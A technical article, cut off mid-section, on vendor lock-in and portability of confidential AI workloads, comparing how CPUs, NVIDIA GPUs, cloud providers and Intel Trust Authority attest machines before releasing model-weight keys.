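# Vendor lock-in and portability of confidential AI workloads across CPUs, GPUs and clouds

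## What a confidential AI workload depends on

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on them. Ordinary encryption covers files on a disk and traffic on a network, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with them, and whoever administers the machine can then usually read them. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement of what is running inside the TEE, which a remote party can check before sending anything secret. This check is called attestation.

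The technique suits AI models well because their weights, the numbers that training produces, are expensive to produce and easy to copy. An owner who wants to run a model on somebody else's server can send the weights encrypted and withhold the key until the server has proved its state. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement to model providers who want to keep exclusive control of weights on a customer's premises. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for AI services that protect users' data, the weights or both.

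The proof, however, comes from particular products. An owner who has built every check around one chipmaker, one GPU maker and one cloud may find it slow and expensive to leave any of them, which is vendor lock-in. Portability is the ability to move a confidential workload to another chip or cloud and keep the same checks, policy and keys. Following a single job from beginning to end helps show where the lock-in arises.

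### The CPU's evidence

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a chapter of a reference design last updated in June 2026, describes the steps for running a company's model on a rented GPU server. The company builds and signs a disk image containing the operating system and model server, encrypts the model's weights, and deposits the key with a key service along with rules for releasing it. The server's operator then receives the image and the encrypted weights. At this point the company isn't yet tied to any vendor, because encrypted files can be stored on any disk.

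A confidential AI workload first becomes tied to a CPU vendor's technology when the operator starts a confidential VM, a whole virtual machine that runs inside a CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE). The two main technologies are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Both encrypt the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, never holds. The operator can still shut the VM down, and neither technology fixes bugs in the owner's code.

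Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how the AMD version proves what it has loaded. A small security processor on the chip adds the initial memory one page at a time and keeps a running hash, a short fingerprint of everything so far:

new digest = SHA-384(previous digest, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

Changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final digest. Once the virtual machine is running, it can request a report of about one kilobyte that includes this digest, the firmware versions and 64 bytes chosen by the virtual machine. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip, and AMD issues a certificate for that key.

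Intel also produces a signed measurement, but in a different way. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025) that a TDX machine records its launch state in one register and its later boot stages in four more. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, then signs the result, with certificates that lead back to Intel. The two companies' signed measurements therefore differ in layout, in what each field covers and in who certifies them.

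*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the parties names. The confidential VM is the attester, which produces signed measurements of itself, called evidence. AMD or Intel is the endorser, which vouches for the attester's ability to sign honestly.

The owner now depends on that endorser completely. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one", and that trust has already failed once. On the first generation of SEV-SNP chips, researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the seed from which the signing keys are derived, which is enough to forge reports. A patch closed their initial entry point, but before the patch, an owner whose checks could verify only AMD's reports would have had no other chip to move to.

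### The cloud's additions

On a server in the owner's own building, the evidence comes straight from the chip. In a public cloud, the provider often adds its own layer because the hardware's launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, which is the first code to run. The measurement includes the kernel and its settings only if the operator uses a special boot method. To record the rest of the boot, clouds supply a virtual TPM (vTPM), a software version of the security chip that keeps a chain of hashes of each component as it starts.

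A physical TPM keeps its stored state inside the chip, whereas a vTPM typically keeps it in a file on the host. That file is often encrypted, but Eisoldt and colleagues point out that encryption alone does not stop someone from tampering with it or restoring an old copy. Their review of the leading clouds found that all of them kept control of critical parts of the trusted software and some intervened in the standard attestation process. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) adds that tenants often get assurance about the platform and the launch but see little or nothing of the code that runs afterwards.

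Eisoldt and colleagues mean this as a criticism of security, since the whole model assumes an untrusted cloud. It also matters for portability, because each cloud's wrapping changes the form of the evidence. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trustee, an open-source attestation framework, has to treat two chipmakers' technologies as four distinct platforms: plain Intel TDX, plain AMD SEV-SNP, Azure's TDX behind a vTPM and Azure's SEV-SNP behind a vTPM.

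AMD's certificates can also vary by cloud. AMD maintains separate key seeds for clouds that enrol with it, and reports signed under this scheme do not identify the individual processor, which some providers prefer for privacy. An owner's rules that approve processors by their identifiers will not work with these reports.

### The GPU's driver and reference values

The CPU's protection does not extend to GPUs, where a large model does most of its computation. A confidential GPU has its own protected mode and signed proof of its state, but NVIDIA's version also needs a confidential VM on the CPU side. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the two connect on the H100. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential VM, negotiates keys with a processor on the GPU using the SPDM protocol. Each side then encrypts data before placing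 it in a shared buffer that the host can see, and the other side decrypts it. The GPU blocks direct access to most of its own memory but does not encrypt that memory while running.

Gu and colleagues had to piece this together from patents, talks and experiments because only the driver's kernel module is open source. The owner therefore relies on a design that outsiders can only partly inspect.

The GPU proves its state by signing a report with a key that it derives at boot and certifies with an identity key embedded in the device. Checking that the firmware is acceptable also requires reference values, the measurements that approved firmware should produce, which a reference value provider publishes. NVIDIA is both the reference value provider and the endorser for its GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, each build of the driver and of the GPU's boot firmware generates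 a set of values, which NVIDIA signs and hosts in a central repository. Each entry is specific to a version. For example, IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* lists one for driver 535.104.05 on a single GPU family.

A small incident shows how closely a confidential AI workload depends on its GPU vendor. NVIDIA introduced a repair for certain Hopper GPUs that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changed measurements that attestation checks, so NVIDIA issued an advisory for drivers r550.0 to r550.90.12, stressing that any resulting failures were not a security vulnerability. The hardware was authentic and working, but an owner who saw a failed check could not have known that without NVIDIA's explanation.

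NVIDIA's protected mode does not support two CUDA features that normally let programs built with newer tools run on an older driver (NVIDIA, 2025). An owner therefore has less freedom than usual to change the program and the driver separately.

### The verifier

Once the GPU is in its protected mode, a service or program called the verifier checks the evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. It first sends a nonce, a fresh random number. Software in the confidential VM collects this evidence and the measurements of the guest system, all bound to the nonce so that nobody can replay an old answer. The verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, compares the measurements with the reference values and applies its policy. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates. If every check passes, it issues an attestation result, usually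 a signed token listing claims about each component.

A composite attestation is a single appraisal that covers several components. The nonce shows that the CPU and GPU both responded recently, but it doesn't show that they are in the same machine, which is a separate property called binding.

The workload's owner has some choice of verifier. Cloud providers run their own, Intel sells one that can check TDX machines and NVIDIA GPUs together, NVIDIA offers one for its own devices, and an owner can run Trustee. The choice of verifier limits which hardware the workload can use, because every platform has its own evidence format and a verifier needs separate code for each. That code has to parse files that an attacker may have written. In the existing frameworks that Sadri Sinaki and colleagues examined, a bug in one platform's plugin could compromise the checking of all the others, so operators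 have good reason to limit how many platforms a verifier supports.

An owner who changes verifier still depends on the chipmakers. The Intel and NVIDIA system in *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) relies on Intel's certification service to check the CPU's evidence. To check the GPU, it checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked and downloads NVIDIA's reference values. A site without an internet connection can store the reference values in advance, but they still come from NVIDIA.

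### The key service

The result goes to the relying party, which is whoever acts on the verifier's conclusion. Here, that is the key service. RFC 9334 gives a nearly identical example, in which a service holds a machine-learning model, or the key to one, and releases it only after attestation succeeds.

The key service applies its own policy to the result and, if the result passes, sends the key over a secure channel. On AMD hardware, the confidential VM helps establish that channel by creating a key pair and placing a hash of the public key in the report's 64 free bytes. The key service can then verify that the connection ends inside the attested VM. After receiving the key, the model server decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

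The policy and the list of accepted verifiers tie the owner to this service. Rules for key release must refer to claims in the verifier's tokens, and many of those claims are specific to one vendor. For example, a rule about the GPU driver may refer to "x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version", a claim defined in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. One company may also supply both the verifier and the key service, as Fortanix does in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, though NVIDIA says that other key managers could take Fortanix's place.

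All of this is strict by design. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists ten layers of a deployment for the operator to record, from the motherboard to the network, and calls for tests that an altered guest image or a GPU outside its protected mode causes a refusal. Owners want this strictness, but it also means that a key service will treat a legitimate move to new hardware much like tampering until somebody updates the rules.

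### Four meanings of portability

When a supplier describes a confidential workload as portable, it is worth asking which of the following it has in mind:

- The program runs elsewhere.
- A verifier can check its evidence elsewhere.
- The same policy applies there.
- The key service will release the same keys there.

The program is the easy part of a confidential workload to move, at least between CPUs. In NVIDIA's reference implementation, the same Ubuntu guest needs no extra patches on SEV-SNP or TDX, although the host software, launch settings and virtual firmware differ. Much of the research on portability also covers only the program. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) surveys the software layers that let one application run on several kinds of TEE, but explicitly excludes attestation and GPUs.

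Suppose the owner moves this image from an AMD server in its own building to an Intel server in a cloud that uses vTPMs. The guest boots and the model server is ready to start. A verifier with code only for plain AMD reports cannot read the new evidence, so the owner adds code for it. The policy still requires an AMD launch digest and minimum AMD firmware versions, which do not appear in Intel's evidence, so someone has to work out the corresponding Intel values and judge whether they are equally strict. Even then, if the key service accepts results only from the old cloud's verifier, the weights stay encrypted and the workload cannot serve requests, although it is portable in the first sense.

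Some of these problems arise even without a change of vendor. Newer AMD processors add a fifth component to the firmware version number in the attestation report, so a verifier has to read that field differently depending on the processor family.

Standards help with part of the problem. RFC 9334 defines the attestation roles, RFC 9711 a syntax for tokens, and SPDM the messages that pass between a device and its host. Vendors still decide what to measure, how to lay out the evidence and what many of the claims mean. Birkholz and colleagues also expressly leave the verifier's method of validating signatures on evidence unstandardised.

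Owners and suppliers have responded in four ways. Some use the cloud's own attestation service and accept the dependence. Others prefer a verifier that the cloud does not run, which reduces their dependence on the cloud but not on the chipmakers. A third group wants a shared format for attestation results, so that a key service can work with many verifiers. The fourth approach, and the most demanding, is to build a single design that runs on several vendors' hardware and handle the differences oneself. The choice among these depends largely on whether a verifier can confirm that a CPU and a GPU belong to the same machine, whether the same workload can run on another vendor's chips and drivers, and whether a key service can release the decryption key for the model weights to a workload on another cloud.

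## The case for each cloud's own attestation service

Letting the cloud provider check its own machines is the easiest of these approaches for a workload's owner, who writes little or no verification code. Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all rent out confidential VMs, and each runs a service that can examine evidence before anyone hands over a key. But confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, and here the provider decides whether that protection is working. How much this matters depends on what evidence the service examines, which differs a good deal among the three clouds.

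### What the customer no longer has to do

Azure has the most complete service, Microsoft Azure Attestation. When an AMD-based confidential VM starts, the platform sends the hardware report to Azure Attestation, which checks the firmware measurements and issues a token. Azure's key store accepts the token and releases the keys that decrypt the vTPM's saved state and unlock the operating system's disk. Microsoft says this happens at every boot without customer action, and that the VM starts only if the check succeeds.

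A customer who did this alone would have to keep the chipmakers' supporting files up to date. Checking Intel's evidence, for example, requires certificates, revocation lists and a list of the firmware versions Intel considers current, all of which change over time. Azure keeps copies in a service called Trusted Hardware Identity Management (THIM), so attestation does not depend on reaching Intel's servers. THIM also defines Azure's security baseline, the minimum a machine must meet to pass. According to Microsoft's *Trusted Hardware Identity Management*, Azure raises this baseline more slowly than Intel does because a sudden change could cause outages for customers who have not updated their Intel software.

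Many customers will welcome that, but it means Azure is making a security decision for them. A machine with older firmware could pass Azure's check and fail one that used Intel's latest list. Azure Attestation also ignores the date by which Intel was due to replace a cached file, which other verifiers may enforce. Curtis (2025) reported in *Azure THIM has expired*, an unanswered post on Microsoft's support forum, that a company's services could not start because the cache was serving expired data from 2023. A single post can't show how common the problem was, but it is an example of the cache causing an outage, which it was meant to prevent.

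Azure also pairs regions for availability, so if one fails, the other answers attestation requests at the same address. However, customers cannot create new accounts to host attestation policies in the failed region until it recovers. Microsoft's *Attestation* says the service is free, comes with a service-level agreement and handles several kinds of TEE. It also says that a self-built verifier gives customers full control, which may help with regulators, but that one built for Azure may still need THIM.

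Microsoft has an answer to the objection about trust, too. It runs the checking of evidence, the evaluation of policy and the signing of tokens inside an enclave, a small protected area based on Intel's older SGX technology. A customer can test this claim in three steps:

1. Take the certificate for the key that signed the token, and extract the enclave's own signed evidence from it.
2. Check that this evidence contains a hash of the signing key.
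3. Compare the enclave's signer measurement, which identifies who signed its code, with the value that Microsoft supplies through its support desk.

This proves that code signed by Microsoft produced the token, but not what the code does, and only government customers can read the source. Microsoft records the service's signed releases in a public ledger that nobody can edit afterwards, to make secret changes harder. The security firm IOActive reviewed the ledger service in 2025.

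### How Azure builds its evidence

In an Azure confidential VM, the customer's operating system runs on top of a paravisor, a software layer that Microsoft supplies. The paravisor sits inside the protected VM and provides the vTPM. It has more privilege than the operating system, which Microsoft says cannot reach the paravisor's secrets.

Microsoft describes the evidence as a chain:

1. While the operating system boots, the vTPM stores hashes of the components in its registers.
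2. On request, the vTPM signs the register values with its attestation key. The signed result is a quote.
3. An Azure certificate authority certifies the attestation key.
4. The AMD or Intel hardware signs a report that contains a measurement of the paravisor and a hash covering the vTPM's public key.
5. The chipmaker's certificates vouch for the signature on that report.

The link between the vTPM and the hardware is one field in the hardware report:

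report data = hash(vTPM public keys, selected VM settings, 64 bytes chosen by the guest)

If somebody substituted a vTPM with a different key, the hash would no longer match. The hardware therefore attests to the paravisor, and the paravisor's vTPM attests to the operating system. Azure Attestation checks the chain and issues a token, which Azure's key service can require before it releases a secret. The token lasts eight hours, and customers cannot shorten that, so a key service that looks only at the expiry time may be relying on a check made hours earlier.

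This design offers portability within Azure. The interface is the same for Windows and Linux, and for AMD and Intel processors, so an owner can change chipmaker without rewriting the software that collects evidence. But the owner depends on Azure's format. The file a guest retrieves starts with a 32-byte Azure header, which the hardware does not endorse, followed by the AMD or Intel report and then Azure's list of claims. Even Intel's own verification service, Intel Trust Authority, needs special settings for Azure. Intel tells customers to name Azure as the cloud and enter the fixed location of the paravisor's key.

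An owner who moves an SGX workload to another cloud cannot keep using Azure Attestation. Microsoft says the service does not support SGX attestation outside Azure because it relies on THIM, which is "currently designed to support only Azure Confidential computing nodes". This answer covers enclaves and not confidential VMs, but the reason is broader, since Microsoft says Azure Attestation needs the THIM baseline to validate TEEs in general.

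THIM matters even to an owner who avoids Azure Attestation, because on fourth-generation and later Intel Xeon Scalable processors, an Azure VM can get the Intel certificate for its processor only from THIM. Azure registers these machines with Intel indirectly and does not give VMs the file that Intel's service would need to return the certificate. Intel still signs the certificate, so Azure could withhold it but not forge it.

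### How Google Cloud builds its evidence

Google puts less of its own software between the guest and the chip. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the processor technology determines what signs the evidence. A Google-managed vTPM signs a record of the bootloader and kernel. On SEV-SNP and TDX machines, the guest can also use open-source tools to request a report signed by the hardware.

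To use Google Cloud Attestation, the built-in verifier, software in an ordinary Confidential VM requests a quote from the vTPM and sends it to the service. The service compares the quote with reference values and policies that Google maintains, using endorsements that it collects from the hardware makers. It returns a token, which the VM presents to whoever holds the secret. That party can supply a nonce in advance and check for it in the token.

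The tokens are more portable than the verifier. They follow the IETF's token standard, and Google Cloud offers a version that a relying party can check offline against a root certificate. Google lists an external key manager from Thales as one possible recipient.

But Google Cloud says the verifier "can only be used with AMD SEV Confidential VM instances". Plain SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, does not protect memory integrity. The evidence is signed by a vTPM that Google manages, so Google is checking evidence produced by its own software. Google recommends the service only "if your trust model allows it". An owner who wants evidence signed by the chip has to use SEV-SNP or TDX and either run a verifier or find one elsewhere.

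Google's page about the service itself gives a wider description that includes evidence from Intel's TDX module. That page also covers Confidential Space, a separate product that runs a customer's container on a locked-down Google image, and lists it with both AMD SEV and Intel TDX. The TDX support therefore seems to belong to Confidential Space, and the page does not establish support for every TDX machine on Google Cloud.

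For GPUs, Google gives customers a tool that runs on the VM and checks NVIDIA's report. Google's instructions include the kind of platform-specific knowledge that makes a cloud's help valuable. GPU attestation can fail with a mismatch in measurement record 9, and the fix is to stop the VM completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the guest does not work. An owner with an independent verifier would see only a failed measurement and would need to read Google's page to learn how to fix it.

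### How AWS builds its evidence

AWS has two separate methods, and its built-in verifier handles only one of them.

The first uses AMD SEV-SNP. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* shows how to request a report and verify its signature with the open-source tool snpguest. The customer then compares the launch measurement with the value expected for the firmware. Dedicated hosts sign the report with a key unique to the chip, while shared hosts use a key that AMD issues for AWS. According to AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*, SEV-SNP on shared hosts is available only in Ohio and Ireland and adds 10 percent to the hourly price. The document lists no GPU machine types.

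The second method, which AWS (2025) announced in September of that year, uses a vTPM called NitroTPM. The customer builds a machine image, and the build process also produces reference measurements of everything in it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes what happens next:

1. The customer writes the reference measurements into the policy of a key held in AWS Key Management Service (KMS).
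2. The running machine asks NitroTPM for a signed document containing its actual measurements and a public key.
3. The machine attaches this document to its request to decrypt something.
4. KMS compares the two sets of measurements. If they match, it encrypts its answer to the public key in the document, so only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

KMS both verifies the attestation and manages the keys, which makes this the simplest of the three designs to use. It works in every commercial AWS region. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025) notes that customers can also check the document with their own software. However, AWS does not describe any AMD or Intel signature in this method, and the proof rests on AWS's own Nitro system, which runs the virtual machines.

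Of the three built-in verifiers, only Azure's checks a report signed by the chipmaker's hardware for an ordinary confidential VM. Google's and AWS's check statements from the cloud's own vTPM and leave the customer to check the chip's report. This greatly weakens the case for the built-in service for an owner of model weights who considers the cloud a possible attacker.

### The three clouds compared

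*Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025), a slide deck for a July 2025 IETF meeting, examines whether a customer can leave the cloud provider out of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. It compares the three clouds on firmware, vTPM location and access to raw evidence. The table below updates that comparison.

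| | Azure | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What signs the evidence | vTPM for the operating system; AMD or Intel hardware for the paravisor and vTPM key | Google's vTPM for the boot; AMD or Intel hardware on SEV-SNP and TDX | AMD hardware on SEV-SNP; NitroTPM for the machine image |
| Is the vTPM inside the confidential VM? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the customer fetch raw hardware evidence? | Yes, but through the vTPM (Sardar: no) | Yes, on SEV-SNP and TDX | Yes, on SEV-SNP |
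| Is the VM firmware open and reproducible? | Partly open on the newest Intel VMs; reproducible builds not confirmed (Sardar: no) | No | Yes |

Sardar asked whether a customer can fetch raw evidence "directly". On Azure, the guest cannot request a report from the chip. But Microsoft's *Leverage virtual TPMs in Azure confidential VMs* says that the VM generates an AMD report at boot and stores it in the vTPM, where customers can retrieve it and verify it themselves. Edgeless Systems, whose software runs on all three clouds, counts this as raw evidence in *Feature status of clouds*. Either answer is defensible, because the customer gets a genuine AMD report but has to go through Microsoft's software to get it.

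The answer on firmware has changed since Sardar's slides. Microsoft announced in *Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs momentum* (simranparkhe, 2025) that a new series of Intel-based VMs would be the first on Azure to use OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor. To verify the paravisor, a customer needs both the source code and the ability to compile it and get exactly the measurement in the hardware report. The announcement does not mention reproducible builds, and Edgeless Systems plans to change its own entry for Azure to "yes" only when Microsoft provides them.

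No cloud is best in every row. AWS publishes firmware that anyone can rebuild, but NitroTPM is part of the hypervisor, outside the confidential VM. Azure runs the vTPM inside the confidential VM, where the hardware measures it, but the code around the vTPM is closed on most of its machines. Sardar adds that on every public cloud, the provider is the only source of information about a machine's location. An owner who may keep weights only in certain countries therefore has to trust the provider about location, whichever verifier checks the rest.

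### Why the same chip produces different evidence

AMD and Intel decide how the hardware measures and signs, but the cloud provider chooses the firmware or paravisor that loads first, which determines the launch measurement. The provider also decides whether the guest can communicate with the chip, where to record later boot stages and, on AMD machines, which type of signing key to use. Two clouds with identical processors can therefore produce valid but very different attestation reports.

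Suzaki, of the Institute of Information Security (IISEC) in Japan, measured these differences by writing sample attestation programs. *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, 2026), a FOSDEM talk, covers SEV-SNP on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and the Japanese cloud Sakura, and TDX on Azure and Google Cloud. The samples use open-source tools where possible, and those on Azure also use Azure Attestation as a verifier.

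On AMD machines, the programs could request a report from the processor through a standard device on every cloud except Azure, where they had to request it from the vTPM. If the customer had locked the vTPM with an owner's password, the programs could not get the evidence. AWS's report was signed with AMD's cloud-specific key, while reports from the other three clouds were signed with the key unique to the chip.

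The Intel results differed more. On Google Cloud, the first three of TDX's four registers for the later boot stages held measurements, while on Azure all four were zero. Azure records the boot in the vTPM instead, which Suzaki's samples did not cover. A policy written for Google's registers would therefore reject every Azure machine. If someone changed the policy to accept zeros, it would no longer check anything about the kernel.

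Suzaki also found that Azure Attestation and an open-source parser printed the same launch measurement with its bytes in opposite orders, perhaps because they were built for different versions of Intel's format. A key service that compared the two outputs as text would wrongly reject the machine.

The clouds also differ in how they handle Secure Boot, which stops a machine from loading unsigned boot software. Azure lets customers change the setting at any time, Google Cloud fixes it once the VM exists, and AWS makes it hard to set up because customers have to supply keys. The CPU's report does not show whether Secure Boot is on. Suzaki concludes that the interface and the results differ between clouds even when the processors are the same, and that this may hinder migration.

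### How much a customer can verify without trusting the cloud

A team from Ericsson and two Belgian universities had already asked how far down this road a sceptical customer could get. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, divided the attestation of a confidential VM into levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

- Level 0: no attestation.
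- Level 1: the hardware is genuine and up to date.
- Level 2: the firmware is also the expected firmware.
- Level 3: so are the kernel and its settings.
- Level 4: so are the operating system and applications.

They then rented SEV-SNP machines on the three clouds and, on 26 March 2024, recorded the highest level a customer could reach on each. A customer who trusted the provider could reach level 4 on all three. Without that trust, the customer could reach level 2 on AWS, level 1 on Google Cloud and level 0 on Azure.

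On AWS, the team rebuilt the published firmware and confirmed that its measurement matched the hardware report. They could not verify anything beyond the firmware because the record of the kernel came from a vTPM in the hypervisor. Google Cloud supplied fresh hardware reports, but its firmware was closed source. Azure supplied only the report made at boot. It contained no nonce from the verifier, so the customer could not rule out a replay.

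Verifying only the hardware and firmware can be as bad as verifying nothing. Scopelliti and colleagues describe an attack on a customer who does this. The attacker gets a genuine confidential VM to load a malicious operating system, which requests a genuine report and places the hash of the attacker's public key in it. The customer checks the report, finds nothing wrong and opens a secure channel to the attacker's computer, which need not have any protection. A model owner would then send the attacker the key to the weights.

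These scores are dated, and several of the reasons for them have weakened. Google has released a tool for checking its firmware measurement, which the team thought might raise Google Cloud to level 2. Google's TDX machines record the later boot stages in Intel's registers, so a verifier no longer has to rely on Google's vTPM for evidence about the kernel. Azure's current format includes the 64 bytes chosen by the guest. If Azure produces a new report after the guest fills in those bytes, a verifier could put its nonce there and detect a replay. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison since.

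The team concludes that an outside verifier could not have raised any of the scores, because it would have received the same evidence from the same clouds. This favours the built-in services. A customer who accepts the provider's word for the closed parts still gets strong protection against other tenants and against an intruder who takes over the hypervisor. If those are the threats the customer cares about, paying an outside verifier to check the same evidence may not be worth much.

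### A test with a GPU

Those studies covered only CPUs. CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested an early-access Google Cloud VM with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, which is closer to what a model owner would rent. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes the company's attempt to build a complete proof covering both processors.

CENSUS started with the CPU. Its engineers packed an Ubuntu kernel, its startup files and its settings into a single boot file, calculated the values Intel's registers should contain, and compared them with the signed report. One boot register matched exactly. They could also reproduce the launch measurement with Google's tool, but Google had published the firmware only as a signed program, without its source code. CENSUS concluded that trusting the firmware required "blind acceptance or significant reverse engineering". The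 engineers also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the official measurement, but found no way to do the same for Intel's TDX module.

In the GPU test, the engineers used Intel's services to check the CPU and NVIDIA's to check the GPU, not Google Cloud Attestation. Intel's combined check of both did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so they linked the two checks manually. The VM created a certificate and placed the certificate's hash in the CPU's signed report. The client then requested the GPU's attestation over a connection secured with that certificate, which tied the attestation to the VM that had passed the CPU check.

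Azure's service covers more of such a machine, but not all of it. For Azure's VMs with AMD processors and H100s, Microsoft names Azure Attestation as the tool for assessing the confidential VM, but someone still has to compare the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values.

CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the firmware running on the GPU but not the driver that loaded it. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the CPU and GPU while the GPU's report still looked correct. The engineers address this by measuring the VM's files to prove the driver's integrity from the CPU side. For a similar purpose, Google recommends Secure Boot, which allows only signed drivers to load. Both remedies depend on how each cloud sets up and records the boot, so an owner who moves an H100 workload from Google Cloud to Azure has to rebuild that part of the proof.

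## The case for a verifier the cloud does not run

When a cloud provider verifies its own machines, the same company rents them out and certifies that it cannot see inside them. A dishonest provider, or an intruder in its attestation service, could issue a passing token for a machine that should fail, and a key service that trusts those tokens would release the key. If someone else runs the verifier, an attacker at the cloud has to forge the evidence, which requires a signing key that the hardware protects.

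Google Cloud itself says that customers in heavily regulated industries, such as healthcare, may need one company to supply the infrastructure and another to attest it. Google Cloud calls this "operator-independent attestation", and Yu, Yeluri and colleagues call it "separation of duties" in *Intel Tiber Trust Authority Integrates with Google Cloud Confidential Space*. The same rule applies in accounting, where the person who requests a payment should not also approve it.

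Scopelliti and colleagues found that an outside verifier receives the same evidence from the cloud as the customer does, so it can't learn any more about closed firmware. But it can check evidence that a built-in service does not. For example, Google's verifier for ordinary Confidential VMs accepts only a quote from Google's own vTPM, while an outside verifier can check the quote that Intel's hardware signs on Google's TDX machines.

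An outside verifier could also make a workload easier to move. If it can check machines on several clouds, the key service needs to accept tokens from only one issuer. The workload's owner can run the verifier or use one run by another company.

### Intel Trust Authority

Intel opened its online verifier, Intel Trust Authority, to the public in September 2023. In June 2025, Intel made it free for customers who rent TEEs from Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud (Intel, 2025). Intel calls it a "neutral third-party verifier" and offers it for its own TEEs, TPMs and NVIDIA GPUs, in clouds and on customers' premises.

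For a model on a GPU server, the check goes as follows, according to a guide that Intel (2026) updated in June:

1. Intel's client software collects a quote from the TDX machine. Through NVIDIA's driver, it also collects a signed report and a certificate chain from each GPU.
2. The client sends all of this to Intel in one request.
3. Intel verifies the TDX quote and forwards the GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
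4. NRAS compares the GPU evidence with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a signed token.
5. Intel checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's token and embeds the token in its own.
6. The confidential VM presents the combined token to the key service.

Intel therefore doesn't assess the GPU. It signs a combined token containing two companies' verdicts, but combining them doesn't by itself show that both are about the same machine.

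By default, Intel issues a signed token whether or not the evidence satisfies the customer's policies, so the key service has to read the token to see which policies matched. Customers can set an option called PolicyMustMatch to withhold the token if the evidence fails. In one of Intel's sample tokens, the GPUs pass, but the CPU's firmware is listed as out of date, with six security advisories. A key service that checked only the signature would release the weights to that machine.

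The sample token expires after five minutes, compared with eight hours for Azure's, so a key service relies on a much more recent check.

Intel documents a limit of eight GPUs per request, which is a common number for one server. Intel and its customers have validated the process for NVIDIA's H100 and B200. If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no token, even though it could have checked the CPU. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, so Intel advises customers to build in retries. It strongly recommends that they supply an NVIDIA API key for production, because without one, NVIDIA does not guarantee availability and may throttle requests.

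Intel can avoid the live call to NRAS by using a local GPU verifier, but this verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Intel also says the verifier's error handling still needs work. An owner who chooses Intel to become independent of the cloud will therefore depend on Intel's services and also on NVIDIA's, which it did not choose.

### How far Intel's service is portable

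Intel says customers can "freely migrate workloads" between their own premises and different clouds with minimal changes to their policies. This claim has some support for TDX machines, because Trust Domain Integrity, a feature generally available since June 2025, lets a single policy cover the virtual firmware, bootloader and operating system on both Azure and Google Cloud. Suzaki found that those two clouds record the boot in different places, so writing such a policy from scratch would take real work.

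However, the reference values for that policy come from Azure and Google, so a verifier that is independent of the cloud still checks against the cloud's own list. Intel can also update Google's firmware measurements automatically, which saves the customer effort but leaves Google to decide which firmware is acceptable.

The claim does not hold for AMD machines. Intel started a preview of SEV-SNP support in June 2024. In a tutorial that September, Intel (2024) told customers to build the software from a separate preview branch, because the main version did not support AMD. In May 2025 Intel announced a public preview for AMD machines on Azure, but customers could use it only in a pilot environment and had to ask an Intel representative for access.

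Intel did not announce general availability of AMD support in its release notes up to November 2025. In April 2026, its documentation's table of contents listed Intel's TEEs, NVIDIA GPUs and TPMs but no AMD technology. By November 2026, the old tutorial's address led only to a general overview that doesn't mention AMD. An owner should assume that Intel Trust Authority cannot verify an AMD confidential VM in production unless Intel confirms otherwise.

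This excludes machines that a model owner might well want. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced a preview of Google Confidential VMs with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, in every region that has the ordinary version. These machines use AMD processors with SEV, and Intel does not list their GPU as validated.

The same 23 June 2026 announcement made Intel Trust Authority generally available as a verifier for Google's Confidential Space. Intel checks the container, Google's operating system and the TDX hardware. The workload can fetch a token from Google or Intel, each at its own local address. Intel's token follows OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, so both AWS's and Google's identity services can accept it. This improves portability because a workload on one cloud can use the token to reach resources on another.

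Even when Intel verifies the workload, Google supplies the reference values for the image and the firmware, and Intel enforces them as the default policy. If Google published a malicious image together with its measurement, Intel's check would pass. The check does prevent Google from giving a passing token to a machine running something that is not on the published list, but this is a narrower protection than "independent verification" might suggest. In a separate item, Lugani and Narjala also announced general availability of Confidential Space on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, but they do not say that Intel's token covers the GPU.

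### Can a chipmaker be independent?

The obvious objection to using Intel's service instead of the cloud's own verifier is that Intel would be certifying its own chips, just as the cloud certifies its own machines.

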